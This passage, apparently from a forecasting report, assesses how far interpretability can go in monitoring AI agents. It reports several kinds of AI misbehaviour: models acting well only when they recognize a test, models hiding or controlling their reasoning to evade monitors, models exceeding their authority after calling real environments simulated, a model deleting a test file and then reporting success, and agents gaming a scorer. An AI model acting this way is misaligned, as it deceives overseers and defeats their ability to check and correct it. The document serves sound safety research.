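Some critics of interpretability think that an advanced AI agent acting in the world will be computationally irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. This means that the only way to learn what it will do in an environment is to run it there. They compare it to a cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells with a simple rule that uses the colours of neighbouring cells to produce the next row. Under some rules, changing one cell in the first row can drastically change the later pattern, and nobody knows a way to find the thousandth row that is much quicker than working through the rows before it. If the critics are right, an auditor can't predict the agent's behaviour from its internals, however good the tools are.

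The argument is strongest for detailed predictions and much weaker for coarse ones. Even in an irreducible automaton, if each cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, a change needs at least 100 steps to reach a cell 100 places away. We can work this out without running the automaton. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's exact moves without running it, but anyone who understands roughly how it works can predict that it will beat an ordinary player. A safety question may also be coarse. To find out whether an agent checks if it is being watched and acts on the result, an auditor doesn't need to predict every line of code the agent will write.

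The critics reply that coarse predictions about complex systems usually come from observing behaviour, and that an intention to deceive may be a fine detail at the level of a system's internals. Biologists, for example, learned that animals have a sex drive by watching them, and still can't read it from the genome. The critics add that a model of the agent that fits every tested environment may fail in an untested one, and that some environments can't be staged, such as a world where someone has broken a widely used form of encryption.

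This is a fair warning about using interpretability to predict, before release, how a model will behave in untested conditions. It doesn't apply to the company's sabotage probe, which reads the agent's activations while the agent is running and only has to recognize sabotage in time for someone to stop it. Smith and colleagues also trained nearly perfect linear probes, which is evidence that at least one coarse property, whether a request is harmful, can be read from the activations without a detailed account of the model. That result may not extend to an agent's intentions, because a request's harmfulness is partly visible in its text and an intention may not be.

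Calling a system "irreducible" also treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Simplified models often work well in new conditions in chemistry but often don't in ecology. Nobody has shown which field interpretability will resemble, so the argument should somewhat lower a forecast of what interpretability will be able to do, but not settle it.

### Short explanations and rare cases

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field's goal of describing a huge model in detail conflicts with its goal of keeping the explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They add that if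 a paragraph were enough, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers. Those cases are often the dangerous ones. Suppose the company has an explanation that is correct for 99.9% of its coding agent's actions, and the agent takes 100,000 actions a month. The explanation is wrong for 100 of them, which could include every act of sabotage.

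Part of this argument is close to a theorem. A kilobyte can hold at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different explanations, and there are vastly more possible terabyte files, so almost none of these files can be described exactly in a kilobyte. But this limit applies to exact descriptions of arbitrary files. Trained networks have more structure, and an auditor rarely needs to reproduce everything a model does. For example, the answer to "Is this sabotage?" is a single bit. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations needs about 4,000 weights to produce that answer, and the auditor can use the probe without memorizing them.

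The warning about rare cases still applies to the probe, because a probe trained on common kinds of sabotage may miss an unusual one. A forecaster should ask for its error rate on rare kinds separately, since those errors would barely change an average over all runs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models, but starting from patterns across many neurons and using them to detect or change properties such as honesty. This approach, called representation engineering, is close to what this report calls probing and steering. They object to building an explanation up from neurons and circuits. Someone who accepts that objection has reason to give a low probability to complete, readable accounts of large models, but not to useful detectors.

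People who argue for theoretical limits also point to the field's record. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but in a 2020 test the maps barely changed when some of the model's layers held random values. This is good evidence against trusting those maps, but it isn't evidence of a theoretical limit. A forecaster who treats it as evidence of a limit will count it twice when they also use the field's record to estimate a base rate.

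### Showing that a mechanism is absent

*Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* distinguishes between "exists" and "all" results, using the example that showing one substance causes cancer is much easier than being able to tell whether any given substance does. Similarly, a researcher can show that a deception mechanism exists with one convincing example, such as a circuit whose removal makes the model stop lying. Showing that there is no such mechanism requires a definition that covers every form deception could take, and a search that would find any of them anywhere in the model, even though the mechanism might stay inactive on every input the researcher tries.

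Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability probably isn't a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though he once thought it was. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A researcher who finds no deception can't be sure there is none, because current techniques leave errors and superposition makes features hard to separate. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough or whether it would take 99.99%. Nanda doesn't expect black-box methods to be highly reliable either, and thinks people have held them to a stricter standard than interpretability. He is unsure of his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI systems doing research might find something that people have not.

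One proposed way round the problem is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If they could explain 99.9% of it, they could discard the rest, along with any deception hidden there. But one participant in the discussion of Nanda's argument said that the explanations available at the time covered perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda also doubted that a reconstruction made from known features is really understood, since the exact strength of each feature may carry information that its label doesn't capture. Discarding the remainder also makes the model perform worse, as happened when GPT-4 was run with an SAE in place.

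A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a deception mechanism. It searches, finds nothing, and assumes that the search never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that the search would find an existing mechanism | Chance of a mechanism after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
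| 99% | 0.11% |

The number in the left column differs from the share of the model that researchers have explained. Searching 30% of the model might reveal a mechanism that leaves traces in many places, but searching 99% would miss one that lies entirely in the unexplained 1%. One reply to the pessimistic view is that researchers can estimate the number in the left column from planted flaws, as long as those resemble natural ones.

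Another reply in the same discussion compares interpretability with medicine. Regulators approve drugs without proof that they won't kill people 20 years later, because the only certain test would take 20 years. Trials and experience have still made most approved drugs safe enough to use. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary failures, which people can notice and correct. It is less reassuring for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, because a drug's effects don't depend on whether it is being tested.

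An unreliable detector can still be useful alongside others. Suppose a language model that reads the coding agent's output misses 10% of sabotage, and a probe misses 20%. If they miss cases independently, only 2% of sabotage will get past both. If the probe catches only what the language model already catches, the company still misses 10%. Nanda values interpretability largely because its mistakes may differ from those of black-box methods. Adding a detector also adds false alarms. If each flags 1% of honest runs, together they could flag up to 2%, which is above the limit for the probe alone in the company's question.

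This argument applies to strong claims, such as a safety case that depends on there being no deception at all. A forecaster should give such a claim a low probability unless someone finds a way to put a firm limit on what the unexplained part of a model can do. The argument doesn't make it unlikely that interpretability will help catch deceptive models.

### Proofs built from explanations

Some researchers are trying to set such limits by proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove guarantees of their accuracy. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single layer and, by my count, about 8,300 weights. The networks' average accuracy is 99.92%.

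The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever receives the most attention. A number that is three larger than another therefore receives about 40 times as much attention. Even for these networks, this short explanation doesn't cover about 0.01% of inputs, those in which all four numbers are small, because the copying step is unreliable for the smallest numbers.

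Anyone can establish a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation should make a cheaper proof possible. If order doesn't matter to the network, for instance, the proof can skip inputs that differ only in order. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof assumes the value that would hurt accuracy most, so the guarantee holds even if the explanation is partly wrong. These are some of the results:

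| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplified versions of two parts | About 2 million | 61.0% |

Knowing how the networks divide into parts reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy stayed the same, but the guarantee fell because the shorter proofs relied on worst-case assumptions about more of what the networks did.

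These worst-case assumptions are the main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models. Suppose 10,000 parts of a model each add an error of +1 or −1 at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 100. A proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four connected components separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors fail to build up, and suggest researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case. Those would be easier to make but wouldn't rule out a rare disaster.

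Later work has extended the method to other small networks. An earlier account of the network that learned modular addition had left its multi-layer perceptron as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the perceptron works and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Wu, Jaburi and their coauthors used proofs to compare the rival explanations of the rearrangement networks. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, with a proof three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. Proofs can therefore settle some disputes between explanations by a mechanical test, which is also useful for writing resolution criteria.

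All of these networks are tiny. Steerling-8B has about a million times as many weights as the networks that find the largest of four numbers, and many layers through which errors can build up. A proof also needs a formal statement of what the model should do. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to state formally, but the company would have to define sabotage mathematically before anyone could prove that its agent doesn't commit it. I think a useful proof of this kind for a leading language model by 2030 is very unlikely. I am much less sure about a proof for a network with a few layers and a million weights.

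*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to handle the unexplained remainder. It borrows from renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to describe a material at a coarse scale without tracking every atom. They average over fine details, adjust the description so that it still gives the right large-scale measurements, and repeat. With repetition, some quantities grow in importance and others fade, which shows what can safely be ignored.

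In a language model, the coarse scale might include the topic and tone of a conversation, which change slowly, and the fine scale might include grammar and individual words. SAEs already show something similar, since a small one may have a single feature for "scientist" where a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and her coauthors want tools that would show when the finer features can be ignored and limit how much those features could still affect the result. Such a limit would address both the errors that build up in compact proofs and the deception that might hide in an unexplained remainder.

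The paper sets out a research agenda, and the guarantees in its title are still an aim. It allows that the tools may provide only diagnostics, which would warn that a simplification is unsafe but not prove that another is safe. It also doesn't claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions under which renormalization works in physics. Nobody yet knows which scale is the natural one for a language model, or whether a dangerous behaviour would show up at the coarse scale. The agenda is a reason not to treat the present limits of proofs as permanent, but it doesn't yet give forecasters a measured rate of progress to extrapolate.

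## How changes in AI systems can help or defeat a technique

Suppose the company's probe passes every test this year. The agent it has to monitor in December 2027 will probably be larger. The agent may also have had far more reinforcement learning, recognize tests more often, or do part of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read. Some of these changes would help the probe, and others could make this year's test results worthless.

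### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, theorized that as models improve, they start out easy to interpret, then become harder, then easier, then harder again once they pass human ability. Evan Hubinger described this theory in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), and Olah confirmed in a comment on the post that the account was fairly accurate.

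The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret. A regression that predicts house prices might multiply the floor area by one number and the building's age by another, so anyone can see how each affects the prediction. Somewhat more capable models are harder to interpret. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. An image classifier too small to represent "dog" might rely on a mixture of fur, grass and leashes. A model with more capacity can represent the concept itself, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human ability. Beyond that, he expected models to use clear concepts that people don't have.

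Olah expected readability to fall gradually in this last stretch. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, he guessed that it uses abstractions human players lack but could understand with effort, and that more alien abstractions would take more effort. Hubinger suspected that readability would fall only for people working without help from AI systems. With that help, it might level off or keep rising.

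Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, thought the evidence for crisper concepts was weak. Image classifiers seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but nobody knew in detail how the networks built them. When researchers searched widely for the image that activated a neuron most strongly, they got pictures that didn't look like anything. Filan also pointed out that clear concepts can be hard to find. Neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even though those concepts are clear to the people who have them.

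Evidence since then is mixed. Superposition makes Olah's explanation of the messy stretch more exact, since a network with too few neurons has to let its concepts overlap. But a larger network also learns more concepts, so the overlap may not ease. OpenAI's finding that SAEs need longer lists of concepts for larger models is some evidence against the idea that bigger models are easier to read, although their concepts may be cleaner as well as more numerous. Most of the readability measures for Steerling-8B improved with scale, but its developers had built it to be readable. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it. That gap could widen even if each concept became easier to read.

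Models don't seem to start using alien concepts at any single level of ability. The tiny network that learned modular addition used a method that no person would have chosen, while expert chess players learned new concepts from AlphaZero, which plays far better than they do. How alien a concept is may depend more on the task than on the model's general ability.

This matters for the company because coding agents are advancing quickly in computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Such an agent could be more capable than its auditors in security but easy for them to follow in other areas, and sabotage might well involve the concepts they find hardest to read. Olah's curve can help anticipate such problems, but it has no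 measured scale, so it can't be used to calculate a probability.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make the evidence for a technique misleading. Suppose a company trains a probe to detect sabotage by an AI agent, using 200 artificial tasks with planted sabotage and honest runs from ordinary work. If the agent's activations represent "this is a test" during the artificial tasks, the probe might learn to detect that representation instead of sabotage. It would separate the two groups perfectly but could still miss every act of sabotage in real use.

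Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports an attempt to measure this awareness from the model's internals. The researchers ran automated audits, in which another model acts out scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, and removed transcripts whose scenarios mentioned testing. They then used an activation verbalizer to describe the model's activations just before each reply and graded the descriptions for signs that the model recognized a test.

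The researchers found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. In one scenario, the model played a cooking assistant told to work paid advertisements into its advice without disclosing them. Its replies showed no suspicion, but one of the verbalizer's descriptions read "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity." The researchers also examined about 2,700 replies from Anthropic's internal use of the model for coding. Only seven (about 0.3%) showed awareness, all of it unspoken.

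Nobody has a ground truth for these figures. Anthropic also built a difference-in-means probe for awareness, but it was noisy and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. The low rate in internal use suggests that the verbalizer rarely gives false positives, but Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real work with stakes like those in the audits.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed it in an early version of the model. They weakened directions in the activations that represented being tested, being monitored, or behaving differently when observed, and ran the audits again. As a control, they did the same with unrelated directions, since any interference might change what a model does. Suppressing the awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to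 misuse the model. Deception increased only slightly, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier Claude models whose awareness was not suppressed. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

OpenAI's models voice such awareness more often than they used to. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. OpenAI also reports that as training went on, Astra's written reasoning referred slightly more often to how the model would be graded or monitored.

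If a tester starts with 3,000 cases without a failure and discards the 41% in which the model voices awareness, about 1,770 remain. By the earlier calculation about miss rates, the upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. That might be tolerable, but the tester can't identify and discard cases of unspoken awareness without some way of reading the model's internals.

Models also sometimes treat real use as a possible test. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an OpenAI study of six models from November 2026. Depending on the model, suspicion of being tested appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mistaking real use for a test can be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in OpenAI's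 system card for Astra that, in some past security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their authority. A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, if the model detects the test and behaves well, or more dangerous, if it takes risks because it treats the situation as harmless.

Evaluation awareness should make a forecaster less confident in any error rate measured on planted cases. It may still improve a probe's chances of beating its baseline, a language model that reads only the agent's output, because the baseline can't detect awareness that the agent never expresses.

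### Written reasoning

Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described such monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

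Forecasts about interpretability often use a model that reads the agent's written reasoning as the baseline, so the comparison changes if that reasoning becomes less revealing. Suppose the company requires its probe to catch at least 90% of the 200 acts of sabotage and at least 20 more than its reader catches. If the reader catches 170 and the probe catches 180, the probe fails the second requirement. If the next agent's reasoning is less revealing and the reader catches only 150, a probe that still catches 180 will pass without having improved. If the probe also gets worse and catches 175, it will beat the reader by 25 but fail the 90% requirement.

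In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at following instructions about their written reasoning, such as an instruction to use only lowercase letters. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. The result did not hold for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI reported that on the same test, with reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

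OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, but the company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. It is also quite confident that architecture changes aren't responsible.

Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's even when nobody asks the model to hide anything. In OpenAI's standard tests, a monitor that saw only the written reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none, and the gap narrowed when its reasoning was longer. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse. Astra can also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning.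 AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instruct it to do so, and the model is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If it cannot, misbehaviour that requires a lot of written reasoning should still leave traces a monitor can find.

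Later reports, however, also suggest that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text can reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in its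 tests of unreleased models.

Reading an agent's written reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. In an AISI simulation described by Exame, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the agent's actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the result doesn't give the number of cases or explain the difference, and in other studies reading the reasoning has helped. This one comparison is weak evidence for a forecast, but it is a good reason to test a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

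As written reasoning declines, probes may get more money and attention, since OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. But researchers can also use written reasoning to check whether they have interpreted activations correctly, and that check becomes less reliable as the text becomes shorter and easier for the model to control. Training a model against a detector, whether it uses text or activations, can make the detector uninformative.

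### Reasoning that never becomes text

An ordinary reasoning model runs each token through its layers, writes text, and uses that text as input for the next step. A looped transformer runs activations through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. These extra passes do some of the reasoning without producing text. Jeremy Kahn reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Fortune, 2026) that, in some studies, looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to use them.

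OpenAI uses loops in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there said they had limited the loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several experts in Kahn's report worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

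A looped model still has activations that a probe can read, but techniques designed for a single pass through each layer may need to be rebuilt. If a block of four layers runs eight times, a circuit graph has to cover 32 layers of computation for that block alone, although the block has only four layers of weights. A direction that represents "cat" on the first pass may represent something else on the eighth. The company could retrain its probe on activations from every pass, but no text would show what the agent was working out on each one.

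A change in architecture probably hurts a technique less when more of the old design survives. Barez and colleagues list the transfer of techniques beyond transformers as an open problem. A looped transformer is still a transformer, so a forecaster should give a retrained probe a better chance of working there than on an entirely new kind of network. If a question specifies only "the most capable model in 2028", the forecaster has to allow for both cases.

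### How more capable models could help

Olah suggested that more capable models might have cleaner concepts. They might also describe themselves better. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 about its own circumstances, 54% of its answers began with the same stock phrase, whereas at most 8% of Mythos Preview's answers shared any run of five words. Leading questions also influenced Mythos Preview less than they influenced early Claude Opus models, and its stated emotions correlated with readings from probes for emotion concepts.

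These are encouraging signs, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because training taught it that answer. Mythos Preview's interview answers often included warnings that its reports could be products of training. Anthropic still considers the reliability of such reports "highly uncertain" and expects this to remain true of future models.

More capable models may also be better at interpreting other models, apart from any research they do on their own. In one of Anthropic's training runs, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite being told not to modify any, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its output, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They were inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that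 their SAEs were too small to have learned the feature. They did not test whether this awareness had caused the deletion.

A better language model could find more of what an SAE misses, and could perhaps explain alien concepts to people, as Hubinger hoped. But its descriptions could also be more convincing when they are wrong. An interpreter closely related to the model it reads may have the same blind spots, a risk AISI has raised about monitors, according to Exame. The company could check for progress by running the earlier test, in which an agent keeps a trained secret, with interpreters of different strengths. If stronger interpreters are more accurate, including on agents from another developer, a forecaster has reason to be optimistic.

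The table lists an early sign to watch for with each change.

| Change in AI systems | Expected effect on interpretability | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity, up to human ability | Cleaner concepts, but more of them to find | SAEs need ever longer lists to reach the same error |
| Abilities beyond the reader's | Features that people struggle to label | Features change the model's output, but experts can't say what they represent |
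| More evaluation awareness | Error rates from tests no longer apply to real use | Awareness is much more common in tests than in real use, or behaviour changes when researchers suppress it |
| Less revealing written reasoning | A weaker baseline to beat, but less text to check readings against | Reasoning gets shorter, models control it better, or they solve harder tasks without it |
| Looped or entirely new architectures | Probes, SAEs and circuit methods need retraining or redesign | Developers adopt designs that do more computation between written words |
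| Training against a detector | A clean reading may mean little | Alarms become rarer, but independent tests find as many problems as before |
| Better self-description and better interpreters | Explanations that are easier to get and may reveal more | Descriptions become more fluent but no more accurate on planted secrets |

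## Estimating the pace of interpretability research

A technique can improve every year and still not be ready when it is needed, because the models it has to explain are also changing. The company with the coding agent has to estimate both how fast its agents will outgrow today's probes and how fast researchers will improve the probes.

### Two speeds

Suppose that the compute behind frontier models grows fivefold a year, and that the scale of model a tool can handle doubles every 8 months. Over two years:

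Frontier models: 5² = 25 times the scale  
Tools: 2^(24/8) = 2³ = 8 times the scale

The gap widens by a factor of 25/8, or about 3.1. Frontier models take ln 3.125 / ln 5 ≈ 0.71 years to grow by that factor, so the tools fall about 8.5 months further behind. If the tools can now handle the frontier models of two years ago, they will then handle models about two years and eight months old.

If the tools' scale doubles every 4 months instead, it grows 64-fold in two years and the result reverses. The tools gain about 7 months. For any pair of speeds,

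change in lag = t × (1 − F/T)

where t is the period, F is the time frontier models take to double in scale and T is the time the tools take. Fivefold growth a year means that F is about 5.2 months, so the tools catch up only if T is shorter than that. Even then it may take a while. Tools that start two years behind and double every 4 months need almost seven years to close the gap.

Nobody has measured T well. The results described earlier don't give a trend, because the partly correct explanation of Chinchilla and the readable circuits of much smaller weight-sparse models meet different standards. A forecaster has to choose one standard of success and apply it throughout. Suppose tools worked on a model of 1 unit in January 2024 and one of 8 units in January 2026, which gives a doubling time of 8 months. If the second result met a lower standard, and the tools would have worked on a model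 of only 4 units by the original standard, the doubling time is 12 months. The tools then fall almost 14 months further behind in two years, rather than 8.5.

Compute is also only a rough stand-in for difficulty. A developer can use five times the compute to train on more text without adding weights to the model, and extra reinforcement learning can break a probe even if the model doesn't grow. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption the answer depends on, which here is T.

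### Choosing a reference class

With so little data on the tools themselves, a forecaster can look at how quickly people came to understand other complicated systems. These past cases form a reference class, which is used to estimate a base rate. They should resemble interpretability research in the factors that control its pace, such as the cost of an experiment or the ease of checking an answer. It also helps to choose the cases before looking up how they turned out.

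Sceptics of interpretability often compare it to neuroscience, and in particular to the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that began in 2013 and aimed to simulate a human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023 without doing so, although it produced brain atlases and shared research tools. Defenders of interpretability reply that one project with inflated goals is a poor guide to a whole field, and that neuroscience has made decent progress over the past twenty years. However, a similar pace would be of little help to someone who needs a working interpretability tool within two years.

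Neural networks are much easier to study than brains. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons at once, and they can't return the brain to an earlier state to repeat an experiment. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, repeat a run exactly, and change a single number to see what happens, so experiments that would take a neuroscientist months may take them an afternoon.

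These advantages may not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that powered early home computers and that engineers understand completely. They simulated it running three video games, so they too could record everything and repeat every run. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were essential for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. These transistors performed simple operations, such as parts of addition, that are not specific to Donkey Kong, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The other methods also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip works.

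Perfect access makes experiments faster, but researchers still need methods that turn the results into correct explanations. Interpretability researchers can partly guard against wrong explanations by testing their methods on networks whose workings they already know, much as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor, and dropping the ones that fail.

The closest comparison is with earlier waves of interpretability research, which Barez and colleagues trace back to well before language models. In 2014, researchers visualized what the layers of an image classifier had learned, and soon others found single neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Saliency maps spread and drew criticism, including the test with random layers described earlier. Work on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers also began to explain models by their attention patterns, which show the words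 a model draws on, and by 2019 were debating whether those patterns explained anything. By mid-2024, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of weights.

A forecaster could estimate how often interpretability techniques succeed from five cases: visualization, saliency maps, attention patterns, probes and SAEs. On the evidence so far, only probes have clearly become practical for monitoring language models. One success in five is 20%, but with so few cases a forecaster might use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure: (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 29%. Counting SAEs as a success too, because they help researchers discover concepts, would raise the estimate to 43%. Since the estimate depends this much on how one technique is classified, a forecaster should use a wide range for the base rate.

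Probes first became popular at least six years before the 2025 result in which they recognized harmful requests almost perfectly. At that pace, a technique that researchers first demonstrate in 2026 would not be dependable by 2028.

The reference classes therefore suggest slow progress towards complete explanations and somewhat faster progress towards narrow detectors. Barez and colleagues similarly expect pragmatic work to have an impact in the short term and ambitious work in the long term, but they don't say how many years either will take. They also expect a short-term impact from automated interpretability, in which AI systems do much of the analysis, a kind of help that none of the historical cases had.

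### Research with a score to improve

AI systems already do some kinds of research well. In one experiment, an interpretability researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on a benchmark of artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of an SAE feature's activations that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true cases it catches). Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report.

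The best earlier SAE had scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. That matched a logistic regression probe, which the researcher had thought no SAE could do on this benchmark. Claude adapted one improvement from a 2010 paper it had found, which the researcher had never heard of.

Claude also made mistakes that a careful person might have caught. It once declared that an idea had failed when a bug had kept the code from testing it. It tended to build on whatever had worked first. It is also unclear whether the gains carry over to real language models. The method from the 2010 paper seemed to break on them at its original setting, and at gentler settings the researcher couldn't tell any improvement from noise. Testing one change properly on a real model could cost more than $1,000, while on the artificial benchmark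 Claude got a fairly clear answer every 20 minutes.

A much larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), reported on agents that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had already asked how alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, can keep up with models that help to build their own successors.

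Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a way of retraining a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five benchmarks so that a method got zero unless it improved all of them. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

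For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

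Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from.

Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because their result comes from a search through more than 150 attempts with feedback after each, while the human figure is an average of single attempts with no feedback. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck, as with the 20 equally good probes described earlier. Chen and colleagues don't treat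 the result as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

Other caveats matter more for a forecast. The benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and the study didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The study also measured whether training changed a model's behaviour, which doesn't require understanding the model.

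### Agents that do interpretability

Two benchmarks test interpretability more directly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in an SAE. The agents wrote their own test sentences and measured which features responded. Their features were nearly as good as those chosen by experts at distinguishing the concept from similar ones, with a top score of 92.9 out of 100 against the experts' 98.9. When the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. The agents often designed sensible tests but then misread the results.

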